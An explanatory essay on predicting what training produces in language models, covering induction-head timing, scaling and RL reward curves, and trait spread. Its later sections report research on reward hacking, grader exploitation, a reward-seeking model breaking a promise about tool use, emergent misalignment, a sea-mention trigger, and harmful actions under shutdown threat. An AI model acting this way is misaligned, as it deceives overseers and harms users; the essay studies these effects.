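Averaged over many settings, the predictions explained 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' answers on linear regression and agreed with 92 percent of their answers on classification. For balls and urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. But the held-out points can be fairly close to the fitted ones, since they come from the same grid of urn counts and training steps.

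A harder test is the moment when a transformer switches from generalizing to memorizing. Setting z to zero gives the number of steps:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The switching time should grow faster than the number of urns, because adding urns increases the fraction's numerator and decreases its denominator, and the exponent is greater than 1. Wurgaft and colleagues found that it did, and they had to train for 10 million steps instead of the usual 100,000 to see the switch with 512 urns. The last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

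This theory comes closer than the others to forecasting what a model can do, but it still requires proxy runs, and its constants don't carry over from one network to another. Wider networks have a smaller β, so complexity counts less against memorizing, and a forecast for a new width requires a new fit or a rule for how β changes. The formula also doesn't apply to the earliest part of training. The main tests used only sequences from urns or rules that the transformer had trained on, so they don't show how well the theory predicts the transformer's answers for new urns or rules.

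The calculation was possible because the experimenters knew how their data arose, so they could write down both strategies and compute the loss and complexity of each before training anything. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the method to extend to a task with four known strategies. For a language model trained on natural text, nobody has a list of the strategies that training might produce, and the method can't assign any probability to a strategy missing from the list. The length of a compressed program is also only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to learn, because some operations that take one line of code may be hard to build out of attention heads, while some that take many lines may be easy.

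## Can the formation of a particular mechanism be predicted?

Researchers understand a few mechanisms in real language models well enough to attempt forecasts like those of Wurgaft's group. The best studied is the induction head, and a formula based on two hyperparameters predicts roughly when it will form.

### How an induction head works

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1 and brings over the weighted average of their contents. An induction head depends on two attention steps in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Brook waved and Ada", with one token per word.

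1. In an earlier layer, a head at every position attends to the token just before it. At "Brook", it copies "Ada" into a spare part of the vector, which then represents both "Brook" and the fact that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a head at the second "Ada" compares "Ada" with these records of preceding tokens. The only match is at "Brook", so nearly all the attention goes there.
3. This head copies "Brook" to the current position, and the output layer raises the probability of "Brook" as the next word.

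The procedure works even if the name never appeared in the training text. It takes two layers because the vector at "Brook" initially contains nothing about "Ada".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, in the same short window in which models acquire more than 75 percent of their final ability to learn from the prompt. It also warned that this timing doesn't prove that the heads are the main cause of that ability.

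### A formula for the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text each, with various batch sizes and context lengths. To detect induction heads, they gave each checkpoint a string of random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This score stays low at first, then rises suddenly, and they counted the start of the rise as the point when induction heads emerged.

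They combined these models with six Pythia models and fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights. For a batch of B sequences with C tokens each, it gives the training step at which the heads emerge:

step = 575,000 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear in 23 percent fewer steps, but the model has trained on 55 percent more text by then. Model size made no detectable difference.

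Predicted and actual emergence, measured in tokens read, had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula predicts emergence. The number of tokens read is the step multiplied by the tokens per step, which varied by a factor of about 4,000 between runs and was known exactly. Even if every model had formed its heads at the same step, the token counts would have varied enormously and a formula could have predicted them. A stricter test fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the step for the other seven. The formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the step, depending on which seven were left out.

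The size of the errors is easier to see in single cases. Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with three seeds in each of six configurations:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted step | Observed step, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
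| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The formula's predictions are off by up to about 40 percent, even though it was fitted using one seed from each configuration. Variation between seeds explains only part of this error, since its standard deviation was between 2 and 16 percent. The accuracy is still quite good for a forecast made before training, over a range from hundreds to tens of thousands of steps.

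For OLMo 2 7B, the formula predicts that induction heads form at about step 265, after 1.1 billion tokens. This prediction is very uncertain because the learning rate at that step was only 13 percent of its peak, and the formula has no term for the learning rate. The model's context of 4,096 tokens is also twice as long as any used to fit the formula.

The formula has no term for the training text either, but the text can determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues described the text with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "Ada Brook waved and Ada Brook left", two of the seven tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 29 percent. The second "Ada" is followed by "Brook" again, but the second "Brook" is followed by "left" instead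 of "waved", so the reliability is 50 percent.

They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different values of the two. The fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For heads to form, about 37 percent of repeated tokens have to be followed by the same token as before if 10 percent of tokens are repeats, and 89 percent if 1 percent are. Anyone with the text can count both quantities before training. But repetition isn't sufficient. In another set of artificial languages, when each token was independent of the one before, heads never formed according to this measure, however often pairs were repeated.

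### Why the timing depends on the data

Theories of much smaller systems explain why there is a delay and why repetition can shorten it. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which only one of T tokens matters. A toy model has to learn which token to attend to and what to do with it. Let a be the extra attention score of the relevant token, w the progress in learning what to do with it, and d the number of dimensions in each token's vector. Near the start of training,

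dw/dt ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

Both start at zero. Attention can't improve until w has grown, because attending to the right token doesn't reduce the loss until the model can use that token. And w grows slowly at first, because the relevant token initially gets only 1/T of the attention. Once both have started to grow, each speeds up the other, and the loss suddenly drops. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d. If the relevant token is repeated in the context (known as burstiness), the plateau is shorter. With B copies, the token gets B times as much attention from the start, and the plateau is 1/B as long.

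Simulations of the toy model matched the theory almost perfectly. An ordinary two-layer transformer behaved similarly, but with different exponents that also depended on the optimizer. The theory therefore predicts the direction of each effect, but the exponents must be measured again for each setup.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads pairs of items and labels and then must give the label of one of the items. They proved that symmetries in the data confine all of the network's weights to patterns described by 19 numbers. When they trained the network, only three of these numbers grew large, and together they formed an induction head.

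The strength of each part's training signal determines the order in which the parts grow. The output layer learns first, from a signal of about 1/N, where N is the number of pairs, because untrained attention averages over all the pairs. The matching step in the second layer depends on two such averages, so its signal is about 1/N² and it takes time proportional to N² to learn. The first layer's attention to the preceding token develops last, soon afterwards. The proof assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, tokens are random vectors, and every training step uses the whole data distribution. When Zucchet and colleagues trained more ordinary transformers on a similar task, the delay grew as N^2.25, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied the delay by 4.8 instead of 4.

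These results seem to contradict the formula for language models, in which induction heads form sooner when contexts are longer. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more repeated pairs and more tokens to learn from at each step. The artificial tasks isolate the effect of making the token harder to find.

The evidence on repetition also differs between settings. In Zucchet's experiments, burstiness made the head appear up to four times sooner, but too much of it led the model to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent label. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages of real text with more or fewer repeated pairs, repetition clearly strengthened the heads. Its effect on timing was in the direction the theory predicts, but was small enough to be due to chance.

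Data can also favour a different mechanism. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a small network to label items, using labels it could either memorize or look up in the prompt. More classes made memorizing slower, and more copies of an item in the prompt made the induction head form faster. Reddy suggests that the two mechanisms develop at separate rates until the loss is close to zero, when the slower one stops improving. When a few classes were common and many were rare, the network memorized the common ones and used the prompt for the others.

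*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that the training signal for the induction head is proportional to burstiness. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), more burstiness tended to make a network skip an early memorization phase.

### Sudden gains at random times

Forming an induction head is one of several changes in attention that come with a sudden gain on a task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such gains in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks included finishing a copy of a string, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the recipient in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. For each model, the researchers searched the saved checkpoints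 for the first one that ranked the correct token highest.

The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. On the copying task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million weights, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

To test whether attention was responsible, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, leaving all the other weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. This is causal evidence that the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But the evidence concerns single prompts, and different strings in the same copying task could become solvable at different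 times, so even the ability to copy doesn't seem to appear all at once. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of influential heads for two such strings overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent expected by chance.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, each output bit depends on a few of the input bits, and the model must learn which. With 16 input bits, the model learned the output bits one by one, in sudden jumps. With 32, it usually made no progress in 10,000 training steps unless each output bit depended on one input bit or on all of them. When they nudged attention towards the right pattern, the long plateaus disappeared. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern.

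From these results, a forecaster can say that models will learn a pattern later when contexts are longer, and that larger models will tend to learn it sooner. The forecaster can't use them to predict the step at which a model trained with a particular seed will learn the pattern, or whether a small model will learn it at all. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple.

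The effect of size also appears to conflict with the timing formula, which doesn't depend on size, but the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues used random repeated tokens and models with at least 50 million weights, whereas Baherwani and colleagues used specific prompts, some of which probably require several attention patterns at once.

### Do capabilities come in units?

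If single skills appear suddenly, it is puzzling that the overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation with three parts. What a model learns consists of discrete units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful units first. And the frequency with which the units help to predict a token follows a power law, so the k-th unit is used with frequency

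p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that each unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it is used. A model with the first n units then has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the units it lacks:

L − L∞ ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

For example, if α is 1, the frequencies fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms after the tenth sum to 0.095 and those after the twentieth to 0.049, so learning twice as many units roughly halves the excess loss. The loss drops slightly each time a unit is learned, and thousands of these small drops together form a smooth curve.

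If every unit takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If a unit must be used τ times in the training data for a model to learn it, the rarest unit the model can learn from D tokens satisfies D × p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

The hypothesis therefore links the two exponents in Hoffmann's formula. A size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the original estimate of 0.28. But the later refit gave about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, and under the hypothesis the data exponent cannot exceed the size exponent.

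Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss also followed a power law. This shows that the explanation can work when the data have this structure.

To look for units in a language model, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, on the theory that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The Pythia models' loss fell with model size with an exponent of −0.083, which implied a group exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2,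 so it agrees with that prediction, but it agrees just as well with the −1.34 implied by Hoffmann's size exponent.

Baherwani and colleagues regard their sudden gains as support for the hypothesis, and continuing a numbered list was one of the skills that jumped. Other evidence is less favourable:

- For most tokens, the loss improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most tokens depend on many units, but they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.
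- A jump in performance can hide gradual learning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks slowly built up internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task.
- Frequency doesn't fully determine the order. In Baherwani's task with 16 bits, every output bit occurs equally often, yet the model learned them at different times, and in a different order with each seed.
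- Rare skills can take less time than the hypothesis assumes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare one took about twice as long to learn instead of ten times.

The last result concerns the optimizer. Methods like Adam rescale the gradient, so step size depends less on the strength of the training signal. The common task mostly determines the direction of the steps at first, but once the network has learned it, the network takes nearly full-size steps on the rare task.

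The smooth power law in the loss isn't strong evidence for units either, because other theories also produce one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives it from the barriers a network must overcome during training, without assuming that any skill's frequency follows a power law.

If the hypothesis is even roughly right, it may be possible to forecast capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text, as Michaud and colleagues propose. For an induction head, this means counting repeated pairs of tokens. Like counting facts, the method has no obvious extension to complex skills.

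### Mechanisms that nobody has listed

All of these forecasts concern mechanisms that researchers had already found in trained models. The timing formula predicts when induction heads will appear, but researchers had to discover induction heads first. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns taken from a later checkpoint, and Michaud and colleagues found their units in the gradients of a trained model. The proof by Muşat and colleagues comes closest to an exception, since it narrows the possibilities to 19 numbers without assuming an induction head, but they still had to train the network to see which three would grow.

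A list of known mechanisms can be incomplete even for a very small model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million weights, which had already been the subject of several papers. They measured how sensitive the prediction of each token was to small changes in each head, and drew a map that places tokens with similar sensitivities close together. The map showed the induction circuit, as expected, but it also showed a separate cluster of spaces and line breaks that nobody had noticed before, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a structure for counting them.

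The maps for three other seeds looked very similar, so the main structures in this model seem to depend mostly on the training text and the architecture rather than on chance. This suggests that a forecast could in principle have included the spacing structure, but no existing method would have predicted it before training.

A complete list of mechanisms would still not show how they combine into a capability. Even the role of induction heads in learning a task from examples in the prompt is disputed. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt in which a different set of heads is mainly responsible for this ability. Models trained on the same task can also form different mechanisms. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, three-layer transformers trained to predict tokens from pairs in their context learned three different solutions.

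## Does prediction carry over to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Induction heads form during pretraining, when the model is trained on a fixed body of text. Developers then change its behaviour in post-training, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a grader scores them. Halfway through a stable reinforcement learning run, developers can forecast its final score quite well. Changes in the model's behaviour outside the trained tasks are much harder to forecast, and some of the broadest changes surprised the researchers who found them.

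### The model writes its own training data

In pretraining, the specification includes every token that the model will see. In reinforcement learning, it includes only the problems, the grader and the settings. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a common procedure called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in their experiments, and the training program compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

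advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

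What a model can learn therefore depends on what it can already do. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, 81 percent of groups contain a right answer, compared with only 1.6 percent if it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. Each success also makes the next one more likely. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, explores this rich-get-richer effect.

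In reinforcement learning, the model writes its training data as it trains, and each batch of answers depends on the weights that earlier batches produced. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model and its data change together. The forecaster can't count the facts in the corpus in advance, because the model hasn't written it yet. Data attribution is also difficult, since removing one problem changes all the answers the model writes afterwards.

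The pretraining text still matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this with games in which using a key, the familiar action, usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the training corpus showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to make it, and reinforcement learning closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible strategy. When the switch was rare in the corpus, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference for the key.

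However, counting a model's successes isn't enough to predict which of its decisions will improve. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model had tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole improved sharply mattered much more.

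Runs can also diverge because of chance in the sampled answers. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) started 60 runs from the same 2-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts in the same order. The model set the reward for each of its own answers. Some runs produced models that claimed human-like feelings, one produced a model that professed loyalty to a political party, and others produced models that wrote hyphenated nonsense. This is an extreme case because no outside grader kept the rewards consistent.

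### Extending the reward curve

With a fixed grader and a stable recipe, the average score is much more regular. Khatri and colleagues describe it with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate on validation problems after an amount of compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

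Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 60 percent, B is 2, and the midpoint comes at 4,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The formula then gives 40 percent at 4,000 GPU-hours, 52 percent at 8,000, 58 percent at 16,000 and 59 percent at 32,000.

The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the extended curves. When they repeated one recipe three times, the fitted ceilings varied by about ±2 percentage points.

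These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining loss. They use the first part of a run to predict the result at two or three times that length, whereas Marin extrapolated 300-fold from smaller runs. A curve close to its ceiling is also easy to extend. In the example above, a forecast of no improvement after 16,000 GPU-hours would be less than 2 points too low at 32,000.

Predicting that a recipe which starts badly will end well is a more convincing test of the fit. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and the curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted this correctly. Such predictions are useful because the recipe that is ahead early on may not finish ahead. Small batches, for instance, performed better at first and then fell behind.

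The constants are specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in one version of the recipe, but made little difference in the final version. Khatri and colleagues do not give a law that includes model size and pretraining compute, which they leave to future work.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. The two laws must eventually give different forecasts, because the sigmoid levels off while the straight line rises past 100 percent, which no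 model can score.

Some evidence suggests that the weights also change regularly. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounts for over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning, and the weights move along it at a nearly constant rate. Extrapolating from early checkpoints made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance. Early in pretraining, by contrast, the straight-line approximations of Meterez's group failed almost immediately.

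These results all concern stable recipes. On the more varied reward curves in the Tea Leaves benchmark, the best forecasters reduced the baseline's error by less than half.

We can also predict a model's score without knowing what it learned to earn that score. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs mainly taught models to put answers in the required format. Accuracy rose sharply when answers had to be in that format to count, but only modestly when correct answers counted in any format. In four test environments built for *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in their answers. In some cases, a shortcut became more common while the ordinary score held steady or improved.

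### Why some traits spread

A trait can spread without earning any reward of its own, if answers that have it tend to be better in some other way. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this. Let z be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without, and let w be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Then

change in the trait's rate = Cov(w, z)

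Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than the others.

Suppose that 20 percent of a model's answers to a problem include a check of the result. Answers with a check are right 60 percent of the time, and the rest are right 40 percent of the time. If a training step multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.1, the share of answers with a check rises from 20 to 20.3 percent. If training does nothing except favour right answers, eventually all answers are right and 27 percent of them include a check. In this example, we can therefore calculate the final share of answers with a check from the starting model.

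*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a simple table of actions trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the experimenters varied a trait's correlation with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation reproduced these changes exactly. If no action displayed the trait, it could not spread, even if actions with the trait would have earned a high reward.

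The equation holds for any change in probabilities once w is known, so the exact match isn't a forecast. In a table, w can be calculated from the rewards, but in a network the same weights produce every answer, so rewarding one answer can change the answers to quite different prompts.

The equation helps explain what happens without a grader. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a persona or belief and then fine-tuned each generation on text written by the one before. The trait mostly faded or stayed the same, and in one setting it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. If nobody selects among the outputs, they contain the trait at roughly its current rate, and answers with the trait have no advantage.

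Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for larger systems. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes the grader will reward.

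Variety could have this effect because it limits how often a local trick can be rewarded. Suppose a run has 100,000 graded attempts. If they are all in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded up to 100,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be rewarded 100,000 times. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. But reading the instructions carefully also works everywhere, so we can't tell from the count alone which general strategy will win.

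### Measuring reward-seeking

It is hard to tell whether a model is reward-seeking, since a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the model's developers prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read the opposite. They then compared how often each copy used comprehensions:

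grader gap = rate when the grader favours them − rate when the grader opposes them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second uses them 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always writes loops the same way has a gap of zero, and one that follows its developers' preferences has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while comparisons that didn't involve a grader stayed close to zero. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected more than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a tool and then could not finish its task without it. This belief affected whether the model kept its promise far more at late checkpoints than at early ones.

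To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. The average gap was 86 points for one based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker exploiter based on Kimi K2.5.

The trend in o3 fits the idea that reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run, and the experiment didn't vary how diverse the training was. Because the method needs a checkpoint to measure, a developer could use it to extrapolate a trend during a run, but not to predict the gap before the run starts.

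### Surprises from narrow data

Some of the least expected results come from fine-tuning, even though it looks easier to forecast because developers choose its data in advance. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then also advised a bored user to try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, training a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds made it express nineteenth-century views about women.

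A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning shifted the model's general character, because the model had learned in pretraining that somebody who secretly puts security holes in code is likely to be malicious in other ways too. But a forecast based on that explanation would have been wrong for a later experiment. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable reinforcement learning tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and complied only when the researchers added a visible grader and told it that its answer would be graded.

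Misbehaviour can also depend on something that testers wouldn't think to put in a prompt. Qureshi, summarizing Evans's research, describes a model trained on harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes for other food. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context.

The effect of fine-tuning data depends on what the model learned before, so knowing the data exactly isn't enough to predict the result. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on those same preferences. Afterwards, the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, and the second favoured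 accessible products in art and fashion.

Training on another model's output can pass on a trait that even a close reading of the data would not reveal. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. When a model that favors owls generates lists of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers comes to favor owls more than it did before. According to Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, the effect generally requires both models to have the same initial weights or base models that behave alike.

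A straight-line approximation helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have moved by a small amount Δ. On any input x, their outputs differ by about ∇f(x) · Δ. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and learning rate η, its weights change by

δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ) × ∇f(x)

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

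δ · Δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. If the student had started from different weights, its gradients would be different, and the term would no longer be a square and could be negative.

This calculation doesn't use any results from the owl experiment, so someone could have done it before the experiment was run. But it gives only the direction of the change, not how many lists of numbers it takes before the student names the owl as its favourite animal.

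### Forecasting a shift from the data

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to predict such shifts before fine-tuning. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, researchers average a network's internal values over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. They then compare each proposed training answer a with the answer a′ that the model would have written itself:

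projection difference = average of (h(a) − h(a′)) · v

Here h stands for the internal values and v for the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A large positive difference is a warning that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait. The calculation requires the model that will be fine-tuned, but not the fine-tuning run.

Each vector covers only one trait that somebody thought to check. Vectors for malice and flattery would not have shown that fine-tuning on old bird names leads to old-fashioned views about women. The method is also harder to use for reinforcement learning, because the model writes the training answers during the run.

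In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments to relate their behaviour there to their training history. They identify salient features as an important influence on that behaviour. These agents are much simpler than language models, and it isn't obvious what counts as salient in a conversation.

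Developers especially want to know how far good behaviour spreads. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, this improved results on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on unrelated tasks. Li's group found that training Qwen3-32B on explanations of the intended values before fine-tuning cut its rate of harmful actions from 54 to 7 percent in scenarios where it faced being shut down. Nobody has tested whether that improvement lasts after reinforcement learning.

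Other results are less encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. Jack Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and may change a model's character only in narrow contexts. All of these groups learned how far the training generalized by testing the finished models.

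Developers therefore rely heavily on measurements taken during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misalignment across reinforcement learning steps and using the counts to decide whether to continue or change a run. Once a trait appears in a model's sampled answers, a developer can measure how common it is and how strongly it correlates with reward, then estimate how much it will grow in the next part of the run. If a trait hasn't appeared yet, the measured correlation is zero whether or not the trait is about to emerge. A correlation measured on the training problems also doesn't show how the model will behave elsewhere, which is why researchers could explain the insecure-code and bird-name results only after they saw them.

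## Do chance and computational complexity rule out a shortcut?

Nobody foresaw the insecure-code result, but a better theory of training might have predicted it. Two obstacles could remain even with a perfect theory. The result of a training run may depend on random details that the forecaster doesn't know, such as the seed. And even if the forecaster knows every detail, training the model may be the fastest way to work out the result. Both obstacles limit predictions of some properties of a model. They matter little for the loss, and they matter more for some capabilities than for others.

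### Changing a single weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tiny change to the weights alters the rest of a training run. They trained a small image classifier up to some step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Then they trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, so any later difference came from that change.

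To find out whether the copies had reached different solutions, they tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two final sets of weights, w and w′:

barrier = largest value of L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′), for α between 0 and 1

Suppose both copies end with a loss of 0.1, and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 1.5. The barrier is then at least 1.4, and the copies lie in separate valleys of the loss. If they had stayed in the same valley, the barrier would be close to zero.

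At the start of training, changing one weight in one copy was enough to produce a large barrier between the two copies. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5 percent of the way through the run. Halfway through, only a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't remove the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order. But the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially, the way it does at first in a typical chaotic system.

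Processors also differ in how they round numbers, which changes the weights slightly. Two laboratories that start the same run with the same seed on different hardware will therefore probably end up with different weights, and a forecast of the exact weights would have to account for the details of each processor's arithmetic.

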